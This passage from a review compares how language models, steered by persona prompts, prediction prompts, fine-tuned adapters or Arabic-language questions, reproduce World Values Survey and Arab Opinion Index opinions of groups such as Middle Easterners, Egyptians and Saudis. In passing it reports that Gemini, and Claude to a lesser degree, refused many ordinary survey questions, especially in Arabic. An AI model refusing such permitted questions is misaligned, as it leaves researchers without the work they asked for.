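The unsteered model's answers varied less than the survey respondents' answers. In every group, persona prompting reduced this variation further, while OpinionGPT increased it. OpinionGPT often overstated how much the members of a group disagree, but in the political groups the answers from all three versions varied less than the respondents' did.

Modal collapse is the extreme case of too little variety, where all the valid answers among the 500 are the same. If a model gave some other answer even 1 per cent of the time, the chance of not seeing it in 500 draws would be below 1 in 100. The table shows how many of the 193 questions had modal collapse.

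| Group | Persona prompting | OpinionGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 17 | 6 |
| Conservatives | 10 | 6 |
| Germans | 13 | 7 |
| Americans | 11 | 0 |
| Latin Americans | 6 | 0 |
| Middle Easterners | 10 | 0 |
| Men | 7 | 0 |
| Women | 9 | 0 |
| People over 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Old people | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The counts support a weaker claim than that of Williams and colleagues, who argue that a persona often collapses the answers into a single stereotype. On average, the personas had no more complete collapses than the unsteered model, which had 10, and five of the ten personas had fewer. Even the liberal persona collapsed on only 17 questions, or 9 per cent. Persona prompting must therefore have narrowed the answers mostly on questions where some variety remained. Fine-tuning, by contrast, removed most of the complete collapses.

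Liberals had the most collapses and were the only group that persona prompting did not bring closer to the survey. The persona's "progressive" view of the world may have led Phi-3 Mini to answer like a typical American progressive, while the survey group includes everyone in any country who chose the left end of the scale. The study did not test this explanation.

A plausible reason that OpinionGPT represents Middle Easterners less well is that its answers vary too much. Modal collapse cannot be the cause, since the Middle Eastern adapter did not collapse on any question. Whether too much variety does more harm than too little depends on how much a group's members agree. On the earlier religion question, where the group split 40/30/20/10, an even spread of answers is closer to the group (a distance of 0.167) than the best single answer (0.267). If the split were 80/15/4/1, always giving the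 most popular answer would be much closer (0.087) than an even spread (0.413). Too much variety would therefore increase OpinionGPT's distance most for groups whose members agree on many questions.

OpinionGPT's answers were in fact about as scattered as an even spread. For a question with *N* options, the normalised variance of an even spread is

$$V_{\text{even}}=\frac{N+1}{12(N-1)}$$

which gives 0.139 for four options and 0.102 for ten. OpinionGPT's average was 0.109. This doesn't prove that its answers were even, because very different distributions can have the same variance. But it makes the missing comparison with an even spread more important.

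Reversing the order of the options added some of this variance. When half of the answers have one mean and half have another, mixing them adds a quarter of the squared difference between the means to the variance. With a difference of 0.2, this is 0.01, or roughly a tenth of OpinionGPT's variance and an eighth of the personas'. The true contribution is probably larger, because the difference varies from question to question and squaring gives large differences more weight. At least this part of the apparent disagreement comes from Phi-3 Mini's preference for later options, not from the group.

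The fit also varied by topic. OpinionGPT was closer to the survey than the unsteered model on all 12 topics. It did better than persona prompting, or about as well, on every topic except ethical values, which covers questions such as whether divorce or cheating on taxes can ever be justified.

### Correlations between questions

A distance score treats each question separately. Williams and colleagues argue that a representative model should also reproduce the links between answers to different questions. For example, if groups that value religion highly also tend to want more respect for authority, the simulated groups should show the same link.

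To test this, they first computed each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered answers:

$$A_{s,q}=\sum_r \tilde r\,P_s(r\mid q)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of questions, they then calculated the correlation between the group averages across the ten groups. It is +1 if the two averages rise together in a straight line, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The 175 questions form 15,225 pairs, so the survey and each steering method each produce a list of 15,225 correlations.

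They compared the lists in two ways. The first is the correlation between the two lists, written $\rho$, which shows whether the pairs with high correlations in the survey also have high correlations in the model. The second is the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of the difference between a correlation in the survey and the same correlation in the model:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i^{\text{survey}}-u_i^{\text{model}}\right)^2}$$

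where $u_i$ is the correlation for pair *i* and *n* is the number of pairs.

For a lower reference point, they shuffled the survey's ten group averages separately for each question, which destroys any real link between questions. For an upper one, they split each group's respondents into two random halves and compared the halves. They also repeated the test after averaging the questions within each of the 12 topics.

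| | Questions: $\rho$ | Questions: RMSE | Topics: $\rho$ | Topics: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled survey | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the survey | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Both methods did far worse than a second sample of real people would. With a $\rho$ of 0.158, the personas' correlations account for about 2.5 per cent of the variation in the survey's correlations. OpinionGPT's, with a $\rho$ of 0.090, account for less than 1 per cent. Noise in the survey can't explain these low values, because its two halves agreed almost perfectly. The random choice of 500 answers can't explain them either, because redrawing the answers changed each $\rho$ for questions by only about 0.01.

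The RMSE figures look better than they are. Correlations between shuffled sets of ten values have a mean square of 1/9. An RMSE of 0.849 for the shuffled survey therefore implies that the real correlations have a typical size of

$$\sqrt{0.849^2-\tfrac{1}{9}}\approx 0.78$$

A model whose correlations were all zero would have an RMSE of 0.78, so OpinionGPT's 0.638 and the personas' 0.679 are only moderately better. A model can also lower its RMSE by getting the general level of the correlations right, even if it doesn't capture which pairs are more closely linked. This explains how OpinionGPT can have both a lower RMSE and a lower $\rho$ than the personas.

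A typical correlation of 0.78 is very high for survey questions. The correlations are this high because each is calculated from ten group averages. They describe how groups differ but do not show how a person's opinions are related. In the paper's opening example, people who support one policy tend to oppose another. The experiment could not test for such patterns because Phi-3 Mini answered every question separately, and no simulated respondent answered more than one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging by group loses information, and propose having the model fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the previous ones.

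There is a second complication. The group averages come straight from the marginal opinion distributions, so a model that got all of those exactly right would also get every one of these correlations right. The test adds something only because the distributions are wrong, and what it adds is a check on whether the errors preserve the differences between groups. An invented example with four groups and two questions shows how this can come apart from closeness:

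| | Question 1: groups A/B/C/D | Question 2: groups A/B/C/D | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.20/0.30/0.40/0.50 | 0.40/0.50/0.60/0.70 | – | +1 |
| Model X | 0.38/0.36/0.34/0.32 | 0.52/0.54/0.56/0.58 | 0.10 | −1 |
| Model Y | 0.40/0.50/0.60/0.70 | 0.60/0.70/0.80/0.90 | 0.20 | +1 |

Model X gives every group nearly the same answers, close to the average of all four groups. Its error is half that of Model Y, but it puts the groups in the wrong order on question 1. Model Y's answers are all too high, but the differences between groups are exactly right.

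OpinionGPT's results resemble Model X's. Its answers were closer to the survey than the personas' answers, but the differences between its groups were almost unrelated to the differences between the real groups. This strengthens the suspicion that much of its improvement came from a general change in how Phi-3 Mini answers surveys rather than learning what Germans or Middle Easterners think.

Williams and colleagues suggest another reason for the low correlations, compatible with this one. OpinionGPT trains a separate adapter for each group, so the adapters may come to differ in ways unrelated to the groups' opinions. The personas all use the same unchanged model, Phi-3 Mini, so their answers can reflect whatever it has learned about the differences between groups.

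The correlation figures need more caution than the distance scores because they changed drastically between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 version, Williams and colleagues reported a $\rho$ for questions of 0.594 for OpinionGPT and 0.625 for persona prompting, and concluded that both methods preserved the links between questions moderately well. For topics, OpinionGPT was ahead, at 0.449 against 0.362. The version published in July has 0.090 and 0.158 for questions and puts the personas ahead on topics, with no explanation of the change. The average distances and the collapse counts are the same in both versions, and the figures for the shuffled and split survey are almost the same, so the change must come from how the researchers processed the models' answers for this test. The published figures supersede the earlier ones, but other researchers should repeat the test before anyone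 relies heavily on the result, since the correlations for questions fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 without any change in the reported distances.

### One small model, in English

Phi-3 Mini was small even when it came out, and small models follow instructions less reliably. Between 5 and 15 per cent of each steered version's answers were invalid, compared with a non-response rate of under 3 per cent among the survey's real respondents. The model's small size may also explain its strong preference for later options. A larger model could respond quite differently to the same personas, so the gap between persona prompting and fine-tuning may not hold for other models.

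All the questions were in English, although few of the survey's Middle Eastern respondents would have answered in English. Williams and colleagues suggest that prompting in Arabic might improve the match for that group, but OpinionGPT's adapter would still be trained on English-language Reddit posts.

The experiment also steers towards only one trait at a time. A 60-year-old Egyptian woman who places herself on the political right belongs to four of the ten groups, but each of the four adapters covers only one of these traits. If the model fits both older people and Middle Easterners badly, the study can't show whether it fits older Middle Easterners even worse, or whether older respondents outside the West are partly responsible for both low scores. The study also doesn't cover adults under 30, because its only adapter for younger people was for teenagers.

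## Newer models answering as Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans

Williams and colleagues tested one small model and asked all their questions in English. In July 2026, another team published a comparison that used four more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They asked the models World Values Survey questions in local languages, and their prompts named single countries instead of a region.

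The researchers used 101 questions and 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. They chose questions that make sense in any country and left out those about a respondent's own life, such as happiness or health. Three of the 101 are lists, including one of qualities that children should learn at home, and each list counts as one question.

### Four prompts and the distance they removed

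Each prompt gave the question and its answer options in the language of the pair, then asked for one of the options. The only difference between the four prompts was a sentence before the question:

| Prompt | Added sentence, in its English version |
|---|---|
| Language only | None |
| User's country | "I am from Jordan." |
| Persona | "Answer as if you are from Jordan." |
| Prediction | "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" |

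The user's-country prompt describes the person asking, so a model has no clear reason to answer as a Jordanian. The prediction prompt resembles direct estimation because the model answers about Jordanians without role-playing as one, but the model predicts one person's answer rather than the percentage choosing each option.

The researchers scored each prompt by "directional alignment", which is how much closer it brought the model to the survey:

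$$A=d(b,P_s)-d(r,P_s)$$

Here $b$ is the model's default answer, $r$ is its answer to the prompt being tested, $P_s$ is the survey distribution for the country and $d$ is the distance between an answer and that distribution. A positive value is a gain, meaning that the prompt brought the answer closer to the survey distribution, and a negative value is a loss. The default is presumably the answer to the English question with no country named, because the language-only prompt has its own gains and losses.

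The table shows the average distance that remained after each prompt, with the gain in brackets.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 (−0.005) | 0.336 (0.007) | 0.313 (0.031) | 0.270 (0.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 (−0.010) | 0.292 (0.018) | 0.291 (0.019) | 0.293 (0.019) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 (0.012) | 0.324 (0.038) | 0.309 (0.059) | 0.291 (0.075) |
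| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 (−0.034) | 0.324 (−0.007) | 0.297 (0.020) | 0.283 (0.034) |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three prompts that mentioned a country. GPT-5.4's distance fell 21 per cent with prediction, from 0.343 to 0.270, and 9 per cent with a persona, from 0.344 to 0.313. The starting points differ slightly because the model left different questions unanswered under each prompt. Prediction did better than the persona in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude.

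A larger gain from prediction did not always leave a model closer to the survey. Gemini gained 0.075 and Claude only 0.019, but Gemini started further away, so they ended up at almost the same distance, 0.291 and 0.293.

### Why prediction might beat a persona

The researchers suggest that the prompts set different tasks. A persona prompt may produce the model's own answer with some adjustment for the country, while a prediction prompt asks directly about other people. The wording could add to this difference, because all four prompts ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure. After a persona instruction, that could mean either the Jordanian's view or the model's. The researchers did not test the prompts without this ending.

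The scoring may also favour prediction. Suppose a model perfectly simulates the group in the earlier religion example, splitting its answers 40/30/20/10 as the real people do. If researchers take one answer at a time, its average Wasserstein distance from the group is

$$0.4(0.333)+0.3(0.267)+0.2(0.400)+0.1(0.667)=0.36$$

A model that always gives the group's median answer scores better, at 0.267, although its answers show none of the group's disagreement. If a prediction prompt leads a model to give a typical answer and a persona leads it to answer as one particular person, the prediction prompt could score better even when the model has no more information about the country.

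Tests that recorded a probability for every option give less support to asking for a prediction. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen ways of asking a model to answer for a country, including one that began with the word "Predict". The wording had only a modest effect on the error in average answers. The best version asked the model to adopt the values of someone living in the country, which is a form of role-play.

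The best format may also depend on the groups and models. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared three formats for American groups defined by race and gender: telling the model who it is, describing someone in the third person, and giving the person's details as interview answers. The interview format came closest to the groups' real opinions. Their survey data had no Middle Eastern category, so they could only check how models described Middle Eastern people in free text. Those descriptions were less varied than those for most other ethnic groups and contained more words that set the group apart.

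A prediction prompt can also shift a model's answers too far. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in the WVS and Pew's international surveys. By default, the Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they asked it how someone from a named country would respond, using six countries, its answers generally moved closest to opinion in the country named.

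On a question about sex between unmarried adults, however, the model's default answers gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent, while about 31 per cent of Russians chose that answer. When the prompt asked about someone from Russia, the probability rose to 73.9 per cent, going from about 30 percentage points below the Russian figure to about 43 points above it. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Durmus and colleagues suggest that limited training data about a country may leave a model with only superficial associations. Their experiment did not vary the training data, so it can't separate this explanation from a general tendency to exaggerate national differences.

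### Large gains on the Arabic questions

In the 2026 comparison, the Arabic pairs had some of the largest gains from prediction. The average gain across Egypt, Jordan and Morocco was 0.121 for Gemini, 0.114 for GPT-5.4, 0.088 for Qwen and 0.036 for Claude. Jordan had the largest gain of any pair for every model except Claude. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain, and Qwen's answers for these three countries got worse.

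These gains show that, on at least some questions, GPT-5.4 had useful information that its default answers didn't reflect. A model with no information about Jordanian opinion could not move consistently towards it when a prompt mentioned Jordan.

A large gain can still leave a large error, and the breakdown by country gives only the gains, not how far the predictions remained from actual opinion. GPT-5.4's gain for the Arabic pairs was 0.104 larger than for Great Britain. If its default answers were more than 0.104 further from Arab opinion than from British opinion, its predictions for the Arab countries were still less accurate than those for Great Britain.

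An earlier experiment shows how much a model's initial distance from a country matters. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models ten questions about values and used the answers to place each model on a map of national cultures. The map's two dimensions run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between the model's position and the country's from 2.42 to 1.57. Jordan, which started furthest away, went from 4.10 to 0.36, while Finland went from 0.20 to 2.43.

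For Jordan, the gain was large and the remaining error was small. Naming the country improved GPT-4o's match for 71 per cent of the countries and territories, and the other four models' matches for 73 to 81 per cent. However, the map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so errors on different questions can cancel out. It also covers values on which countries differ most visibly, such as religion, authority and tolerance.

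Evidence from newer models is less encouraging. Abels and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on ten countries and territories. They used 35 questions outside the set that defines the map, eight of them about confidence in institutions. When prompts named only the country, errors were relatively low for the United Kingdom and significantly higher for less well represented countries. They plotted only one model on the map, Gemma 4 31B, and it consistently fell short of the position of the country it was asked to represent. Jordan was one of the ten, so GPT-4o's near-perfect match for Jordan may not extend to other models or questions.

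Movement in the right direction can also hide errors elsewhere. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, compared Saudi and American personas in JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Their yardstick was the difference between the two countries on six published scores for values such as individualism. In English, the difference between the personas covered 87 per cent of the real difference in the right direction, leaving a shortfall of 13 per cent. But the personas also differed in ways that the published scores did not, by an amount equal to 61 per cent of the real difference. The total error was therefore

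$$\sqrt{0.13^2+0.61^2}\approx 0.62$$

or 62 per cent of the real difference. The largest error concerned long-term orientation, on which the published score is 10 points higher for Saudi Arabia than for the United States. The Saudi personas scored 33 points lower. The personas differed in broadly the right direction under all eight ways of putting the questions, including one in the third person, so this model's success didn't depend on whether it played a respondent or predicted one.

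### Religion is easier than trust

The gains in the 2026 comparison came mostly from topics on which countries are well known to differ. The researchers grouped related questions and measured how far each model's answers moved towards the survey average. On religiosity, prediction brought GPT-5.4 closer by 0.384, Qwen by 0.360 and Gemini by 0.266. The individual questions with the largest gains included belief in God, the importance of God and the choice between freedom and security. GPT-5.4 correctly placed the Arab countries well above the world average on religiosity, and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it.

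Only six of the 101 questions are in the religiosity group. If the measure for question groups is comparable with the overall one, these six account for roughly 30% of GPT-5.4's total gain. A different selection of questions could therefore make prediction look much better or worse.

The models did much worse on questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 greatly overstated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China express. Qwen's answers on trust and democracy moved slightly away from the survey results. The researchers conclude that the models have a coarse picture of each country, which helps them predict views on religion and gender roles but not opinions about particular institutions.

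The scoring exaggerates this contrast, because questions on which people agree leave more room for a gain. Suppose everyone in a country chooses the first of four options. A model that switches from the last option to the first reduces its distance from the average by 1, the whole length of the scale. If people are evenly divided among the four options, the average lies in the middle, and the most a model can gain is 0.333, by moving from an option 0.5 away to one 0.167 away. A model can therefore gain much more on a question about belief in God in a country where almost everyone believes than on a question about trust in the courts in a country that is divided, even if it has excellent information about the divided country.

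### One answer per question

The comparison has 21,008 answers. That is exactly one for each combination of question, pair, prompt and model:

$$101\times13\times4\times4=21{,}008$$

The researchers therefore compared single answers with the full distribution of answers in each country. Even the best possible single answer is some distance from a group whose members disagree, as with the model that always picks the same option. The 0.270 that remained for GPT-5.4 includes this unavoidable distance, but the researchers do not report how large it is. The 0.270 can't be compared with scores based on repeated sampling, such as OpinionGPT's 0.198.

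Asking more than once could only have lowered these distances on average, because under any of the distance measures described earlier, a distribution of answers is never further from the survey than its individual answers are on average. The perfect simulation above has a distance of 0 when researchers pool its answers and 0.36 when they take them one at a time. But single answers inflate the distance both before and after a prompt, so they could make the gain from the prompt look either larger or smaller.

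One answer per question can still show whether a model tends to move towards a country's opinions, because random variation largely averages out over many questions. If chance typically changes the gain on one question by 0.3, nearly a full step on a four-option scale, then the typical error in a country's average gain over 101 questions is about 0.03, or 0.017 for three countries together. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.4's gain of 0.114 for the Arab countries is far too large to be due to chance, while its gain of 0.010 for Great Britain may be due to chance.

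A single answer doesn't show how varied a model's answers would be. A model that always predicts that Egyptians find religion very important could get the same score as one that usually gives that answer but occasionally gives others, so this design can't detect modal collapse. Other experiments suggest that modal collapse is a real concern for country prompts. Abels and colleagues found that answers to such prompts varied much less than real people's, and that making the answers more deterministic increased the error in the average answer with every kind of prompt they tried.

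*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports a test in which ten older models answered every prompt 12 times, with prompts covering 11 countries, including Egypt. Asking for a country's perspective moved the answers partway towards that country, but even across the repeated answers, the models kept a bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

Refusals make the models harder to compare. Claude rarely refused, and most of its refusals were in Arabic. Gemini refused much more often when a prompt mentioned a country, especially in Arabic, and gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction prompts across all pairs, compared with 96.7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Gemini's slightly larger gain on the Arabic pairs may therefore come from a different set of questions. The gain is overstated if Gemini refused questions it would have done badly on, but it may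 be understated if Gemini refused sensitive questions about religion, where the gains were largest.

### A model built for Arabic

If a lack of Arabic text were the main reason models match Arab respondents poorly, a model trained on much more of it might do better. The researchers tested this informally with Jais-2-8B-Chat, from a family of models developed in the United Arab Emirates. According to the developers' technical report, *Jais 2* (2026), the family's training text included more than 600 billion Arabic tokens, over a quarter of the total. The developers also trained the models on tasks involving Islam, Arabic poetry and food.

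Jais gained 0.011 on the Arabic pairs when the prompt gave the user's country and 0.004 with a persona, but lost 0.022 with prediction. All four general models gained from prediction on the same pairs.

This result does not show that Jais represents Arab opinion less well than GPT-5.4 does, because each model's gain is measured from its own default. A model trained on so much Arabic text may already be closer to Arab opinion before any prompt mentions a country, and so have less to gain, just as GPT-4o had little to gain for Finland. A fair comparison would require knowing how far each model remains from Arab opinion after the prompt, which the researchers do not report for Jais. The loss is also small enough to be partly chance, since the rough estimate above gives a typical error of 0.017 for three countries.

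The model's small size is another possible explanation. The version of Jais 2 tested has 8 billion parameters, against 235 billion for Qwen, and the researchers did not test the 70-billion-parameter version. But YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a Russian model of the same size, did not fail in this way. It gained 0.010 from prediction on the Russian questions and 0.020 from a persona. Abels and colleagues also found no clear link between a model's size and its error when the prompt named only a country. To isolate the effect of Arabic text, researchers would need to take two models of the same size and design, trained on different amounts of Arabic, and compare how far each remained from the survey results.

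## Differences within the Middle East and the language of the question

The label "Middle Eastern" covers Iranians, Turks and the people of more than a dozen Arab countries. In *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, Zahraei and Asgari (2025) used 864 survey questions to test how well models match opinions in each of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The first version, posted in October 2025, covered seven models. A 2026 revision covered 26, from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-5.

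### Two surveys and one score

Of the 864 questions, 291 come from the World Values Survey (WVS). The other 573 come from the Arab Opinion Index of 2022, for which the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies interviewed 33,300 people face to face in 14 Arab countries. Seven countries, including Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, have data from both surveys. Iran and Turkey have only WVS data. Algeria, Kuwait, Mauritania, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Sudan have only Index data.

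The countries' scores therefore aren't all based on the same questions. Government and politics account for 82 per cent of the Index questions but 37 per cent of the WVS ones. The newer models in the comparison described earlier did worse on trust in institutions than on religion, so the subjects covered could partly explain a difference between Qatar's score and Iran's.

Zahraei and Asgari asked each model either to imagine being "an average" citizen of the country or to say how one would respond. They scored the answers with

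$$S=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\frac{|a_q-h_q|}{L_q}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $a_q$ is the model's answer to question *q*, $h_q$ is the weighted average answer in the country, and $L_q$ is the length of the scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For questions whose answers have no order, the country's most common answer takes the place of the average.

This score compares averages, not distributions, so the model in the earlier religion example that always picks option 2, "rather important", scores a perfect 1. It would also score 1 in a country where two-thirds of people chose option 1, one-third chose option 4 and nobody chose option 2, since the average there is also 2. A high score is evidence that a model's average answer is close to the country's, but it doesn't show whether the model reproduces how much people there disagree.

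### From Algeria to Palestine

On 29 sensitive questions about subjects such as gender equality, religious tolerance and homosexuality, the score ranged from 0.532 for Algeria to 0.731 for Palestine. On a four-point scale, that is an average error of 1.4 steps for Algeria and 0.8 for Palestine. Algeria's score is very low for this measure, because always giving the midpoint would score at least 0.5 for any country, as the midpoint is never more than half the scale away from a country's average.

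Algeria's opinions may be part of the reason. When Zahraei and Asgari reduced the Index results to a two-dimensional map, Algeria was far from every other country. Lebanon was at one end of the main dimension, with Qatar and Saudi Arabia towards the other. A model that gave typical Arab answers for every Arab country would fit Algeria badly, even if its training text covered Algeria as well as the others. The map is a rough guide, because its two dimensions capture only 41 per cent of the variation between countries and it isn't limited to the 29 sensitive questions.

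The exact ranking of countries deserves little weight. Average scores by topic ranged from 0.48 for social stigma to 0.84 for domestic violence, a wider range than between countries, so a country's score depends heavily on which of the 29 questions its survey included. The score also counts only the questions the models answered, and they left 35 per cent of the sensitive questions about Palestinians unanswered, more than for any other country. On some sensitive questions, models encode an answer closer to the survey result than the ones they give freely.

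The differences in human opinion are easier to establish. One Index question asks whether people would support or oppose a Christian as president or prime minister. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average answer was 2.1 in Lebanon, where the president is by custom a Christian, and 3.1 in Palestine. A model that answers 3 for both countries scores 0.97 for Palestine and 0.70 for Lebanon. Its average of 0.83 is the highest possible for a model that gives the same answer for both.

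Zahraei and Asgari also describe the region as coherent, because the answer distributions of most pairs of countries had a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical. They calculated similarity from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is small even when distributions differ noticeably. If similarity is one minus the divergence, the humans and the steered model in the religion example have a similarity of 0.96, although a fifth of the answers differ. A similarity above 0.9 is therefore compatible with the gap between Lebanon and Palestine.

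### Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish

In the larger study, asking in the country's main language instead of English lowered the score by 0.050 on average, or 0.15 of a step on a four-point scale. The score fell by only 0.016 to 0.033 in Arabic, the language of 14 of the 16 countries, and by more in Persian and Turkish. Williams and colleagues suggested that Arabic prompts might instead bring a model closer to Middle Eastern respondents.

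Poor translation probably doesn't explain that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the questions, and three bilingual reviewers for each language rated a sample of 100 on a scale from 1 to 5. The Arabic translations were rated lowest, at 4.29, compared with 4.54 for Turkish and 4.72 for Persian, yet Arabic had the smallest loss. The pattern could arise because the models have a weaker grasp of Persian and Turkish, but the experiment can't separate a model's command of a language from its knowledge of the people who speak it.

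Switching language moved an answer by an average of 19 per cent of the scale, a much larger change than in the score. Many of the changes must therefore have cancelled out, with some answers moving towards the survey results and others away from them.

Arabic also made the answers for different Arab countries more alike:

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries | 46.5% | 66.5% |
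| Average correlation between two countries' answers | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| Spread between countries, model playing a citizen | 0.456 | 0.384 |
| Spread between countries, model predicting a citizen's answer | 0.396 | 0.264 |

The spread of answers across the Arabic-speaking countries, measured by standard deviation, fell by about a third when the model predicted an average citizen's answer and by about a sixth when it answered as one. The countries' answers therefore became nearly the same on many questions, but some differences remained.

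Identical answers can be correct. If the true averages for 14 countries all lie between 1.6 and 2.4, a model that has to choose a whole number should answer 2 for each. But rounding can't explain the difference between the columns, because opinions in the 14 countries don't depend on the language used to question a model. In the survey data, the countries of the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, form one cluster and the Gulf states another. Iran and Turkey stand apart from the Arab countries, so separating countries by language is partly right, but it misses the differences among Arabs.

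The effect varied by model. Switching to Arabic cut the spread by 52 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 23 per cent in ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic. In the base version of OLMo-3-32B, the spread grew by 66 per cent, which Zahraei and Asgari attribute to the model's inability to process Arabic consistently. ALLaM preserved more of the differences than Llama-3.1-8B but was less accurate overall. It scored 0.706 in the 2025 tests, against 0.758 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.753 for GPT-4o-mini.

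### Gains in an earlier study of Egypt

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that models' answers matched a country's survey responses better when the questions were in that country's own language. They used 30 questions from the World Values Survey and 303 respondents each from Egypt and the United States, matched on sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each respondent to the model, including their region, and compared the model's answers with the respondent's own.

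The score has the same form as the one above, except that a real person's answer replaces the country's average. The table gives the results in both languages.

| Model | Egypt: English | Egypt: Arabic | Change | United States: English | United States: Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.471 | 0.502 | +0.031 | 0.660 | 0.638 |
| AceGPT-13B | 0.462 | 0.495 | +0.033 | 0.546 | 0.511 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.480 | 0.447 | −0.033 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
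| mT0-XXL | 0.452 | 0.467 | +0.015 | 0.532 | 0.578 |

Three of the four models came closer to Egyptians' answers when questioned in Arabic rather than English. The exception, LLaMA-2, was trained mostly on English text. The gain for mT0-XXL, a multilingual model, is doubtful because its share of exactly matching answers fell from 28.8 to 27.1 per cent. All four models matched Americans better than Egyptians in both languages.

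These changes are also uncertain because they are averages over only 30 questions. If switching language typically changes the score on one question by 0.15, the typical error in the average is $0.15/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.027, nearly as large as the biggest gains.

AceGPT and LLaMA-2 allow something close to the comparison that was missing for Jais, the Arabic model in the previous section. AceGPT is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English text, so the two have the same size and design. When asked in Arabic, AceGPT scored 0.048 higher with Egyptians than LLaMA-2 did. When asked in English, it scored 0.018 lower with them, although slightly more of its answers matched exactly. Its score with Americans, in English, was 0.093 lower. This is some evidence that Arabic training helps a model answer for Egyptians in Arabic. But AceGPT's developers also adapted it to Arab culture, so the gain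 may not come from the volume of Arabic text.

Rewording the English prompt helped GPT-3.5 almost as much as prompting in Arabic did. AlKhamissi and colleagues asked it to reason as an anthropologist would, considering the person's circumstances and how members of the culture see the matter. This raised the score for Egypt from 0.483 to 0.510. Zahraei and Asgari simply asked models to reason briefly, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.070 and left GPT-4o-mini's almost unchanged.

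Even a single country's average hides differences between groups. Across both countries, the models matched people of higher social class and education better, men better than women, and older people better than younger ones. The age pattern is the opposite of the one in OpinionQA. AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote the questions in Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not use in daily conversation. They expect a model with enough training in Egyptian dialect to do better when questioned in that dialect, but did not test this.

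### Saudi and American personas

Asseri and Asseri also put their 24 questions to JEV, the model that writes no text, in Arabic. The difference between the Saudi and American personas was in the right direction and 62 per cent as large as the published difference between the two countries, down from 87 per cent in English (see the previous section).

The total error hardly changed, because differences that the published scores do not contain shrank as well, from 61 per cent of the published difference to about 46 per cent:

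$$\sqrt{0.38^2+0.46^2}\approx 0.60$$

The total was 0.62 in English. Asking in Arabic thus reduced both the correct and the incorrect parts of the national contrast. Something similar could explain why the Arab countries' answers moved closer together in Zahraei and Asgari's study while accuracy fell only slightly. If many of the differences between countries in the models' English answers are wrong, losing them would lower accuracy only a little.

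Asseri and Asseri also varied the language of the survey questions separately from the language of the instructions and persona. Putting the questions in Arabic lowered coverage by 29.5 percentage points on average, while putting the rest of the prompt in Arabic lowered it by only 3.9 points, which could be chance. Much of the loss came from a few questions. In English, Saudi personas agreed more strongly than American ones that nobody should break an organisation's rules, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In Arabic, the gap almost vanished. The experiment used only one Arabic translation, so it can't show whether the language or the translator's choice of words caused these changes.

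Prompting JEV in Arabic did not move its answers toward those of its Saudi personas either. On a scale from its American personas' answers (0) to its Saudi personas' answers (1), its answers without a persona were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Tao and colleagues had pointed out that people speak Arabic in countries with different values, so a model can't determine from a prompt's language alone whose values to express.

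The published Saudi and American scores used as the benchmark also contain errors. They come from different periods and unmatched samples, and a second published Saudi profile puts indulgence, one of the six values, at 14 instead of 52. Measured against that second profile, JEV's English personas cover 104 per cent of the national difference, with a total error of 69 per cent.

### Whether the findings conflict

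| | Zahraei and Asgari | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Asseri and Asseri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 16 in the region | Egypt and the United States | Saudi Arabia and the United States |
| Models | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| Questions | 864 | 30 | 24 |
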